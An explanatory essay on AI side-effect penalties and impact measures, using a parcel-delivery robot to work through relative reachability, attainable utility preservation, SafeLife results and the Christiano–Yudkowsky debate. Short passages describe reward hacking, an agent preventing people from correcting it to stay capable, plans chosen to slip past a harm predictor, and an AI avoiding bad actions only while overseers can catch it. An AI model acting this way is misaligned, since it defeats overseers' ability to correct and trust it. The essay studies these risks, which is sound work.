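Still, Turner's claim can be wrong even if the sceptics are right about the amount of knowledge. The formula used by Richens and colleagues includes the person's utility function, and the loss-only column above preserves almost the whole ranking. The parcel home starts in its second-best state, so the penalty must rank all six worse states. For an owner whose preferences are unknown, there are 13,700 ways to choose which of the other seven states are no worse than the start and rank the rest. Specifying one takes about 13.7 bits, compared with 15.3 for the full ranking. A loss-only penalty doesn't produce an aligned agent,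 but it may contain nearly as much information about values as a goal that would.

Harm also depends on facts that a ranking of outcomes leaves out. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. A second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a doctor who looked only at outcomes would have no preference between them. But the second treatment kills some patients who would have recovered without it, and they make up 10% of all patients. To see this, an agent needs to know what causes what, and it can learn much of that by studying the disease instead of asking people about their values.

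Turner no longer endorses grading impact measures by the list of requirements that contained the completeness claim. That retraction covers the whole approach and doesn't identify a mistake in the argument for this claim. Turner had also conceded that an approximate measure of bad side effects might give reasonable results with less effort than a perfect one, and later warned people to be more careful about saying that something requires information about values. Turner argued that an AI that only does small things shouldn't need a full specification of what is good.

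### From one baseline to many

An agent could know whether each state is worse than the baseline, as in the last column of the table, without knowing how bad each change is. None of these papers calculates how much of a ranking these yes-or-no answers reveal, but the parcel home is small enough for us to do so.

With the starting state as the only baseline, the owner answers seven questions, one for each other state. The answers place the open door above the starting state and the other six states below it, in an unknown order. There are 720 ways to order six states, so 720 of the 40,320 possible rankings still fit the answers. The robot can't tell whether a dirty rug is worse than a broken vase, but it doesn't need to if it can always avoid both.

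Suppose the robot works in the home for years. One day it arrives after a child has spilled juice on the rug, and on another after the cat has broken the vase. Each time, the robot has to determine which further changes would make things worse than they are now. The table adds these baselines one at a time, always with the door closed, and leaves out any question whose answer the robot can already infer.

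| Baseline added | New questions | Rankings still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, rug clean | 7 | 720 |
| Vase intact, rug dirty | 5 | 24 |
| Vase broken, rug clean | 3 | 2 |
| Vase broken, rug dirty | 1 | 1 |

After using four baselines and getting 16 answers, the robot has the owner's complete ranking of the eight states. Nobody set out to teach it the owner's values, and it asked only whether one state was worse than another. If it used all eight states as baselines, it would have an answer for each of the 28 possible pairs.

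In general, yes-or-no answers can separate two neighbouring states in a ranking only if one of them has served as a baseline. An agent that has to recover the whole ranking from such answers therefore needs at least half of all states as baselines, or at least 512 if there are ten yes-or-no features. A single baseline needs at most 1,023 answers of one bit each, which is less than an eighth of the 8,769 bits in a full ranking. However, this saving applies only if the agent is always asked to protect the same starting point.

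Patterns in the owner's preferences greatly reduce these numbers. If the owner cares about each feature separately, three answers about the vase, the rug and the door apply in every starting state. They settle 19 of the 28 pairs, those where one state is at least as good as the other in every feature. In the remaining nine, the robot has to weigh one feature against another, such as a clean rug against an intact vase. With ten features, ten answers settle 58,025 of 523,776 pairs, or about 11%. A robot that changes very little would never face most of the other pairs, but an AI that runs a company or reorganises a city's traffic would face them much more often.

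How much an agent must know therefore depends on how many starting points, tasks and trade-offs it will face. A delivery robot that always finds the home tidy, and may refuse a job, can do well knowing only a small part of its owner's values. An AI that takes on any task in any home, and has to choose when every option does some damage, needs to know most of the ranking. Training one side-effect penalty and reusing it everywhere, as Amodei and colleagues hope to do, would save training, but each new use may require comparisons that earlier uses did not.

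Choosing the baseline also takes some knowledge of values. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) says that whether an event harms someone depends heavily on the utility function and on a default level of utility. Under its definition, an event harms a person only if it leaves them both below that level and worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the default for the parcel home is 80 points, a dirty rug counts as harm, but closing a door that the owner wanted open does not.

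A badly chosen baseline can make a penalty useless. If the baseline for the burning building is doing nothing, the mother dies in it. The explosion that kills her then leaves her no worse off than the baseline, so a penalty that counts only losses doesn't penalise her death. Someone has to recognise that a rescue should leave her alive and well, and that doing nothing is therefore the wrong baseline. That takes only a little knowledge of values in this case, but a formula that always uses the same baseline won't provide it.

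### When the outcome is uncertain

The yes-or-no approach is less reliable when outcomes are uncertain, even with a single baseline. Suppose the parcel robot can either drive over the rug, which will dirty it, or squeeze past the vase, with a 50% chance of breaking it. Dirtying the rug leaves the owner with 70 points. Squeezing past the vase leaves an average of 55, halfway between 90 for an undisturbed home and 20 for a broken vase. But a robot that only classifies outcomes as "worse" or "not worse" will risk breaking the vase, because a 50% chance of damage is better than certain damage.

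Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that this is a general problem. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. If an agent may randomise freely among its actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all behaviour exactly as the true reward does or treat all behaviour as equally good. A simplified reward that ignores some distinctions will therefore rank some pair of behaviours the wrong way round. The paper suggests that a reward for a narrow task may have to encode broad human values or risk being hacked, which is probably the closest thing to a proof of the sceptics' position.

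This result is weaker in practice than it may appear. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts reversals that no training process would ever reach. They also prove that if the agent has a finite number of possible behaviours and no two are equally good, some simpler reward drops a few distinctions without reversing any. The two-part ranking of the parcel home does this as long as the robot knows for certain where each plan will end.

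Rough weights may be enough too. In another of their examples, a robot earns the same reward for cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the owner values the three rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, equal rewards never reverse the owner's preference. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot wrongly prefers cleaning the attic and the bedroom to cleaning the kitchen alone. Similarly, a robot can penalize several harms equally if they are about equally serious, but not if one of them is worse than two others combined.

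Skalse and colleagues also mention constraints as an alternative to maximising a reward, and Zhang and colleagues' locked features are an example. A robot that has locked the vase rejects every plan that might break it. But locking the rug as well would again leave the robot with no permitted route.

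## Can an impact measure work without knowing what people value?

If judging which changes matter takes a lot of information about people, an agent might do better to set their values aside and avoid closing off possibilities. A robot that leaves the vase in the parcel home intact can still give the owner whatever they turn out to want from it. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes the hope that an agent that stays able to achieve random goals will probably also stay able to achieve the right one. Measures built on this idea protect vases surprisingly well. They do worse when there are many details nobody cares about, and most of the fixes reintroduce some information about what people value.

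### Three formulas for one vase

Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as

penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(now, s))

where R(x, s) measures how easily the agent could get from situation x to state s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

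Suppose the parcel robot can open and close the door and wash the rug, but can't mend a vase. At the start it can reach all eight states of the home. After breaking the vase it can reach only the four with a broken vase, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. The robot loses 1 point by slowing down beside the vase, so any penalty weight above 2 is enough to save the vase without anyone having to ask the owner anything.

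The formula scores damage by what the robot can no longer do, which may have little to do with how bad the damage is. The table compares the score with how bad the damage is, and its last column gives the example of a rug that the robot can't wash.

| Change | Owner's loss | Penalty if the rug is washable | Penalty if the stain is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door left open | −5 (a gain) | 0 | 0 |
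| Rug dirty | 20 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Vase broken | 70 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rug dirty and vase broken | 90 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The robot now leaves the door open without needing permission, which improves on counting features. But it also drives over the washable rug and leaves it dirty, because the robot only has to remain able to wash the rug. A version in which R falls with every step of the journey adds a small penalty for reversible changes like this one.

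Attainable utility preservation looks at goals instead of states. It asks how much an action changes what the agent could achieve on a set of auxiliary rewards. The version in Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, amounts to

penalty = average over auxiliary rewards i of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing)|

where Q_i(action) is the most the agent could go on to earn on auxiliary reward i after taking that action. The paper also divides the result by what the agent could earn after doing nothing, so that the size of the numbers doesn't matter.

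Suppose each auxiliary reward assigns every state of the parcel home a random number between 0 and 1, and the robot receives the number of the best state it can reach. The best number averages 8/9 when all eight states are available and 4/5 when only the four broken-vase states are left. Breaking the vase lowers the average by about 0.089, or 0.1 after the division. Half of the auxiliary rewards are unaffected because their best state already had a broken vase, but the other half fall enough to produce a penalty.

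Turner and colleagues tried this in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to make the agent take the longer route. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve others, the agent would have needed an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble keeping crates out of corners.

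The future-task approach by Krakovna and colleagues adds a bonus for remaining useful:

bonus = weight × average over future tasks i of V_i(state)

Each future task is to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. V_i is γ^N, where N is the number of steps needed to reach the goal and γ is slightly below 1. If the agent can't reach the goal, V_i is 0. A robot that breaks the vase can't put flowers in it later, and if we ignore travel time, the average V_i falls from 1 to 0.5. When every action has a predictable result, adding a baseline to this method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The future-task approach mainly adds a reason for the penalty, which is that people may want something else done in the same place afterwards.

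Some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. For these tasks, all three methods rely on the penalty's weight, which has to be low enough that the agent will break the eggs but high enough that it won't break a vase to save a few seconds.

The choice of baseline can cause strange behaviour. In one gridworld by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent leaves the sushi alone. But with that baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment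 avoided both problems. But doing nothing can still be a bad baseline, as it was for the burning building. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent could spill coffee over the seats without a penalty.

### One auxiliary reward in SafeLife

Those gridworlds have a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The paper concluded that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then got attainable utility preservation to work in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

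In these tests, the agent earns its ordinary reward by building patterns of grey cells in marked areas or by removing red cells. Green cells don't affect this reward, but the agent can easily destroy them while doing so. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have looked without the agent.

There were billions of possible states, so auxiliary rewards that gave each one a random number would have been far too hard to learn. Instead, the agent spent its first 100,000 steps moving at random, and the researchers used what it saw to train an encoder, a neural network that compresses each screen into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward. The agent then practised maximising this reward for a million steps, to learn how its actions affected what it could achieve. It spent the last 3.9 million steps of a standard run on the real task, with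 a penalty whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
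| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A simpler penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state, prevented more side effects in the second and third tasks, where nothing moved unless the agent disturbed it. But the agent earned less reward with this penalty, and usually none in the last task, where the world changed by itself. Unlike attainable utility preservation, the simpler penalty punished the agent for moving a crate even when the agent could easily move it back.

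These are impressive results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. However, Turner and colleagues scored the agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more levels. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards also made the results worse, which surprised the researchers because extra auxiliary rewards had helped in the gridworlds. They suspect that destroying patterns reduces what an agent can achieve on most goals, so the effect on one goal is enough to predict the effect on the rest, but they leave the question open.

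### Newer tests

Even when these measures work, they leave something out, as one experiment shows. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a gridworld based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, and smashing a vat often gives it a shorter route. The researchers added a penalty based on random goals, similar to attainable utility preservation, but it counts only losses.

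In the simplest layout with an empty vat, the vat survived 3.8% of the time without the penalty and 99.5% with it. When a person was trapped inside, the agent with the penalty still spared the vat 99.7% of the time and rescued the person only 0.3% of the time. Tong and colleagues then added a reward for increasing how well the random goals could be achieved from the trapped person's position. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and the agent still spared empty vats. The extra reward involves no list of human values, but the researchers had to decide that another person's possibilities count, not only the agent's own. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly criticizes the future-task approach and attainable utility preservation for protecting only the agent's own future options.

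In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, partly because the original method has no principled way to choose the weight and no guarantee about how often harm will occur.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* observes that researchers have mostly tested agents built on language models for side effects, rather than training them with a penalty for causing them. *HarvestBench* (2026), for example, measures whether such agents will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions never mention. SafeLife measures whether an agent destroys what lies in its path, but not how much it will give up to avoid doing so. Neither the vat experiment nor *HarvestBench* shows that a measure based on random goals would work in an ordinary home or office.

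### When the real goal arrives later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a theoretical reason for keeping options open. It describes a game between a person who knows the true reward and an agent that doesn't. At some later time t, the person reveals the true reward in full, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as possible. Until then, the agent knows only D, the set of probabilities of the rewards the person might reveal.

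Their theorem breaks the expected score of a strategy into what the agent earns before the reveal and what it can achieve afterwards:

expected score = (1 − γ) × E[sum from i = 0 to t of γ^i × R̄(s_i)] + E[γ^(t+1) × POWER(s_t)]

Here s_i is the state after i steps, and γ makes later rewards count for less. R̄(s) is the average reward of state s across D, and POWER(s) is how well the agent could do from s onwards, also averaged across D. E means the average over everything that might happen. If the reveal has the same chance p of happening at every step, the best strategy before it is to maximise a simpler reward:

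(1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × (average over D of the best score achievable from s)

For example, suppose the parcel robot expects another instruction after the delivery. With probability q, that instruction will need an intact vase, and the robot will lose 50 points if it has broken the vase. The robot loses 1 point by slowing down now and an average of 50q points by breaking the vase, so it should slow down if q is above 2%.

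The theorem justifies keeping options open for an agent that will learn the true goal later. In the game, though, the agent can't affect when the person reveals that goal. Turner and colleagues point out that in a shared environment, an agent trying to stay capable might prevent people from correcting it. They also haven't shown that attainable utility preservation solves the game, and they call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science".

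More importantly for the sceptics, q comes from D, which describes what people are likely to want. A robot that assigns every goal the same probability would treat the vase like any other object it can't repair. Turner and colleagues accept that D is hard to specify, but think existing measures produce reasonable behaviour for many versions of D.

Their own test gives that view some support. In two gridworlds, they compared a cautious agent, which used attainable utility preservation, with an agent that had no penalty, and revealed the true reward after ten steps. When the true reward was to reach the goal without the side effect, the cautious agent scored 472 points more in the world with the crate and 495 more in a world where the side effect was bumping into a person. When they reversed that reward, it scored only 2 points less in the crate world and 20 less in the world with the person.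 They also tried 1,000 random rewards, and the cautious agent did better on 780 of them in the crate world but on only 493 in the world with the person. For a randomly chosen goal, not bumping into someone was about as likely to lower the score as to raise it, though most people would consider it far more important than sparing the crate.

### A bucket of water

Neither the theorem nor the experiments settle whether a formula with no information about people could distinguish the changes they mind from the ones they don't. Armstrong doubts it. He gives the example of a robot whose fastest route involves kicking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This is fine if the water is ordinary, but it destroys something valuable if the water contains a special mixture of salts for an industrial process. We can extend his example with a bucket of rainwater that happens to contain an equally unusual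 mixture of minerals that nobody needs.

Whether a kick is reversible depends on how finely the robot describes the bucket. If it tracks every molecule, all three kicks are irreversible, because the same molecules will never all return. If it records only "a bucket of water", all three are reversible, because the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If it also records the salts, it can distinguish the ordinary water from the industrial mixture, but it protects the worthless rainwater as much as the mixture. To tell those two apart, the robot has to know that somebody wants the industrial mixture.

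Turner replied that the robot can walk around the bucket. Avoiding rainwater needlessly takes only a few seconds, and a robot that avoids all three buckets doesn't have to know which one matters. Armstrong answered that a robot can't avoid every such bucket. In a kitchen, for instance, it can't cook without using up ingredients, heating the air and wearing down the pans, and somebody could in principle want to preserve any of these. Turner's reply works for a robot with a clear floor and plenty of time, but it gets weaker as the robot's work requires more changes to its surroundings.

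Krakovna argues that the example combines two questions. The first is how much the contents of the bucket matter compared with the robot's task, which the designer can settle through the weight on the whole penalty, as with firefighting. The second is how much the contents matter in themselves. The designer can account for this by giving more weight to particular states or auxiliary rewards, so that losing the industrial mixture is penalized more than losing rainwater. Krakovna and colleagues propose such weights for relative reachability, because people value being able to reach some states much more than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. The measure is then no longer value-agnostic, which Krakovna accepts as long as it needs less information than learning values in general.

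### Goals about air

Random goals become less useful as the description of the world gets more detailed, because most physical facts concern things like the positions of air molecules. In the parcel home, breaking the vase lowered the best achievable score on a random goal by about 0.089 on average. Suppose the state also records 27 yes-or-no facts about dust and air currents, all of which the robot can change freely. The home then has about a billion states, and the robot can still reach half a billion of them after the vase breaks. The average loss falls to about a billionth, because even with the vase broken, some arrangement of dust and air will almost certainly score nearly as well as the best state did before.

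The designer could multiply the weight by a hundred million to compensate. But then the penalty for any speck of dust the robot couldn't put back would be as large as the penalty for the vase.

Relative reachability fails differently if the robot can't put the dust back. Each yes-or-no fact the robot permanently changes halves the number of states it can still reach. If crossing the hall permanently disturbs ten specks, the penalty is 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999. Breaking the vase as well raises it to about 0.9995. Almost all of the penalty comes from crossing the hall, so avoiding the vase barely reduces it.

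Tiny effects also spread. In SafeLife, an agent can disturb a moving pattern just by coming near it. In the real world, the air that a robot pushes aside today may alter the weather next month (the butterfly effect). After enough time, the world in which the robot acted and the world in which it did nothing may differ in nearly every small detail. A measure that compares exact states would count all those differences as the robot's impact. Attainable utility preservation avoids part of this problem, because a change in the weather that the robot can't predict doesn't alter what it can expect to achieve. But the method still needs some description of the world.

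In practice, designers avoid these problems by choosing what the agent perceives. The parcel home has three features because somebody left out others, such as dust. A robot with only a camera can't protect the salts in the bucket, since salt water looks like any other water. It will get a chemical sensor only if somebody thinks that chemicals matter. Whatever the designer leaves out of the agent's description can't affect the penalty directly, so the designer has already partly decided what to protect.

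The SafeLife results are some evidence that this choice can be easy. The encoder had no information about which cells were important, yet it produced a useful auxiliary reward from whatever varied on the screen. But the choice of encoding mattered. When Turner and colleagues replaced the encoder with a random formula applied to a shrunken screen, the agent did about as well on the last task, but on the others it had only slightly fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent. SafeLife is also a game with a limited number of cell types, so a crude summary of its screen leaves out far less than a crude summary of a camera's view of a kitchen would.

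### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah thinks it is hard for an impact measure to be objective, safe and useful all at once. An objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one rules out every catastrophic plan, and a useful one still lets the agent do something worthwhile. An agent that never moves is safe by an objective standard, but useless. Lowering the weight of the impact penalty makes the agent useful, but at some point also allows a plan that people would consider a disaster. Adding information about values could make the agent both safe and useful, but the measure would no longer be objective.

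In the SafeLife experiments, an agent with too heavy a penalty stopped moving altogether, which shows part of this trade-off. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and lowering the weight until the agent begins to do its job, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. This is sensible if harmless plans have lower penalties than disastrous ones. It doesn't help with the industrial salts and the rainwater, because the two kicks have the same penalty, so any weight that permits one also permits the other.

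Turner later proposed a different view of impact, in which an event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want. A cracked vase has an impact on its owner but hardly any on a visitor who dislikes vases. A fire that destroys the house affects both, because people need somewhere to live whether or not they like vases. This helps explain how a measure could detect some disasters without information about anyone's particular values, since losing your home, your health or your freedom is bad for nearly every plan you might have.

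Turner's account needs values too, because calculating the impact on the vase's owner requires knowing what the owner wants. Attainable utility preservation instead measures changes in the agent's own ability to achieve auxiliary rewards, but the example of the person trapped in the vat shows that this can differ greatly from the impact on people. The account is therefore a better argument that impact measures can catch disasters affecting almost everyone than that they can protect a particular vase.

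### What a tidy room reveals

If an impact measure needs some information about values, its designers may be able to get it without asking anyone. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged the places where they live to suit themselves.

Their method is a form of reward inference that uses one snapshot instead of a demonstration. The robot considers many possible rewards for the resident, called Alice, each with its own set of weights θ on the features of the room. For each θ, it works out how likely the room would be to look the way it does now:

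p(state | θ) = sum of p(past | θ) over every past that ends in that state

It then chooses the θ that makes the present state most likely, after allowing for its initial assumptions about θ. The calculation assumes that Alice nearly always picks an action that is much better than the others, and picks almost at random when the actions are about equally good. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the present state as Alice's implicit choice among all the states in which the robot might have found the room.

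For example, suppose the parcel robot initially assigns a 50% probability to the owner caring about the vase. An owner who didn't care would have a 5% chance of breaking it on each walk through the hall, so the vase would survive 50 walks only about 8% of the time. With an owner who did care, it would survive 99% of the time. Finding the vase intact after 50 walks raises the probability that the owner cares to about 93%. The robot learns much less about whether the owner likes walking on the rug if the hall would look the same either way.

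Shah and colleagues compared the method with three others in small gridworlds. Each robot combined its penalty or inferred reward with an incomplete instruction, usually to go to a particular door.

| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
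| Pick apples without being asked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, as instructed | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries without being asked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The battery tests show that a value-agnostic penalty can count a change as damage even when it serves what a person wants. Relative reachability penalizes using up a battery because it is irreversible. The robot that studied the room saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running, and inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running. It also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, since a single snapshot could hardly distinguish disliking batteries from using one to run the train. That mistake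 was harmless in this test, but it might not be if the robot next had to tidy the cupboard where Alice keeps her spare batteries.

The far-away vase shows the opposite weakness. Alice's route never passed it, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore learned nothing about the vase and broke it. The robot failed this way because it knew where Alice had started. If it had considered every possible starting point equally likely, some of the pasts it imagined would have included broken vases, and the intact vase would have been some evidence that Alice cared about it.

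The method also needs a lot of information in advance. The robot needs to know exactly how its world works to tell what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. People wrote the list of features, including the number of broken vases, and Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them. Shah and colleagues call the assumptions of known dynamics and handwritten features unrealistic, but they are optimistic about relaxing them. Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to interfere with events in changing environments, because it treats the starting state as the baseline. The toy train is a small counterexample, since the robot gave no weight to the train's position and let it run.

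Krakovna counts this method as evidence for the middle route because it requires no new input from people. The inferred preferences could supply the weights that the bucket of water example seems to require. But the apple test shows that the method also infers what people want done, so it doesn't separate learning about side effects from learning goals. It also works best for things that people have had to be careful with, and the far-away vase was safer with relative reachability. A robot could use both methods, inferring preferences from the room where people have left traces and applying a value-agnostic penalty to everything else.

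## Can an agent simply predict which changes people would object to?

A robot that studies a tidy room learns only about things people have had to be careful with. It could cover much more by predicting what people would say about a change if asked. Paul Christiano proposed this in the comments on Arbital's page about low impact, and Yudkowsky, who created the page, replied. Their disagreement is mostly about what happens when a capable agent searches for plans that the predictor will accept. Language models have since made the predictions much easier to get, but they haven't settled that disagreement.

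Yudkowsky preferred a general measure of impact to a list of bad effects, but Christiano called the list a "straw alternative". A more realistic agent would avoid changing a variable if it predicted that a person would call the change problematic. People wouldn't have to write down every prohibition, only give the agent enough information to predict their judgements. The parcel robot might learn that its owner objects to a broken vase and a cracked mirror, and predict that the owner would also object to a smashed lamp. A cautious agent that predicted badly would suspect that people might object to many changes, and would avoid them all.

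### Big changes and important changes

Christiano argues that an agent that predicts which changes are important, and uses those predictions cautiously, should behave at least as well as one that was first taught a measure of impact. This should hold even if "important", which is value-laden, is too complicated to learn, as long as the agent can learn which changes are big. If 1% of big changes are important, it can give every big change a 1% chance of being important. Any reasonable learner that understands "big" should predict at least as well as this rule, since it could always use the rule itself. Anything else it learns about importance would improve its predictions further.

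Christiano also thought learning had a better track record than working out definitions by hand, and that a learned predictor would fit more easily into existing systems. He doubted low impact would ever have a clean theoretical definition.

The weak step is from good predictions to good behaviour, because an agent with a more accurate predictor can let through more important changes. Suppose there are 10,000 big changes, of which 100 are important, and 99 of those 100 are among the 1,000 changes that involve breaking something. One predictor gives every change a 1% chance of being important. Another gives the 1,000 that involve breaking something a 9.9% chance each, and the other 9,000 about 0.01%. The second predictor is more accurate, with squared errors that add up to about 90, compared with 99 for the first. But if the agent avoids every change with at least a 1% chance of being important,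 it avoids all 10,000 when it uses the first predictor. When it uses the second, it allows 9,000 of them, including an important one.

That trade is excellent if the important change is a dirty rug, but terrible if it's a catastrophe. The agent could be stricter about changes that might be catastrophic, but then it would have to predict how bad each change is as well as whether people would object.

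Christiano saw a version of this problem when he asked whether Yudkowsky was concerned that a predictor could use size as a cautious guide but might in practice learn another rule that worked better in simple environments and generalised worse. One such rule could be "it involves breaking something", which works well in a home full of vases but fails on the bucket of industrial salts, where nothing breaks.

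### Ten checkers and a thousand warnings

Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant a literal list. He worried that teaching an agent the whole category of things to avoid would fail even if the agent generalised from examples. He would have been much less worried if there were a simple, trainable concept that covered everything an AI shouldn't do, still allowed large and useful actions, and worked under strong optimisation.

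Yudkowsky also doubted that caution could make up for poor predictions, because people can check only so much. Suppose ten checkers can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy, for a total of 440. If the AI ranks a catastrophic action 1,000th on its list of worrying items, nobody looks at it. He expected any procedure strict enough to catch the disasters to produce a huge number of false alarms, because the AI would lack the knowledge to tell the two apart.

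The catastrophe is harder to catch if a quick check isn't enough to spot it. Only 40 of the 440 checks are detailed, so it would have to be among the top 40 items to be caught. Christiano's crude rule also gives every big change the same rank. If the checkers picked 440 of the 10,000 changes at random, they would find four or five of the 100 important ones.

The agent could also wait 23 days for the checkers to approve all the changes before making any of them. That might be acceptable for a single large project, but it wouldn't work for an AI that produced 10,000 big changes every day. To bring the catastrophe from 1,000th place to 440th, the predictor has to identify at least 560 of the items above it as less important. A cautious agent therefore needs to learn less about what people value, but this advantage shrinks as it makes more changes.

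Yudkowsky's numbers were only an illustration. Software can now do quick checks far more cheaply than people can, so a company could have a language model check all 10,000 changes. But if the model tends to miss a certain kind of problem, running it 10,000 times won't fix that, whereas ten people might notice different things.

### Plans that get past the predictor

Yudkowsky thought the underlying disagreement was about how much designers need to understand. He feared that a system trained on labelled examples would learn a peculiar version of "dangerous" that would fail once the AI had new options, much as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. If designers understood exactly what "low impact" meant, they could be more confident that their definition would still work. Christiano also considered how an agent's plans change as it gets smarter. A weak agent proposes dumb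 plans, but a smarter agent's plans are cleverer, and some of that cleverness may go into making them appear low-impact.

An agent can choose harmful plans even when its predictor is highly accurate. Suppose 1% of the plans an agent might consider are harmful. The predictor catches 999 out of every 1,000 harmful plans and never rejects a harmless one, so it is right about 99.999% of all plans. Suppose also that the harmful plans it misses earn more reward than any harmless plan because they skip precautions, like the parcel robot's fast trip past the vase. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring plan will then pick a harmful one whenever its search finds one that the predictor misses.

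| Plans the agent considers | Chance that it picks a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% |

The predictor is equally accurate in every row. Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem either, since a test on 1,000 random plans would have a 99% chance of finding no mistakes.

These figures assume that the mistakes are independent, but a predictor that misjudges one plan will probably misjudge similar ones. An agent that never searches among those plans is then safer than the table suggests, but one that does may find many harmful plans there.

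The designer can reduce the risk by making the agent search less hard. A quantilizer, for example, might pick at random from the best 1% of plans instead of always taking the best one. Only 1 plan in 100,000 is both harmful and undetected, so these plans make up at most 1 in 1,000 of the best 1%. The agent gives up some reward, and the designer has to start with a set of plans that contains few harmful ones. But the risk no longer rises towards certainty as the agent considers more plans, which is a good reason to combine predicted objections with this kind of agent.

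People also can't object to what they don't notice. Holden Karnofsky discusses a related problem in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. The designers want an AI to avoid actions that are fairly obviously unintended or dangerous. If they mainly reward it for ambitious results that people couldn't achieve themselves, they may instead teach it to avoid actions that look bad to an overseer who can penalise them. The AI might then stop avoiding those actions once nobody could catch it.

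Even if an agent does nothing to shape people's answers, its designer wants it to predict whether they would object if they knew what had happened. A robot that breaks a vase and glues it back together perfectly may correctly predict that its owner, who doesn't know about the damage, won't complain. Training the robot to predict what the owner would say after learning about it requires examples in which people knew about the damage, and those are hardest to get when the damage is difficult to see.

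### What language models already know

When Yudkowsky and Christiano had their exchange, predicting human objections looked like a hard research problem in its own right. Yudkowsky had earlier imagined two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroyed her music collection. An AI that didn't recognize the music was worth mentioning might leave out something she cared about, but if it reported every effect of each plan, the list would never end. Critics later pointed out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already predict what people care about well enough to handle this sort of case.

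Strimling and colleagues found that newer models predict ordinary social judgements well. But the study covered acts such as crying on a bus, where people judge the act itself. To predict an objection to a side effect, a robot must first predict the side effect. It has to work out that an open door will let in the wind and that the wind will knock over the vase before it can use what it knows about how people feel about vases.

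In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) asked what language models imply for older arguments that alignment is hard. He accepted that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), such as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand people. But they had also thought it would be hard to produce a function that could tell good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that merely understands people's values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie or say nothing.

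Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to providing one. People could ask it about an outcome and get an answer nearly as good as an average person's, and it usually did what they meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett concluded that one part of alignment was easier than MIRI had suggested, but did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

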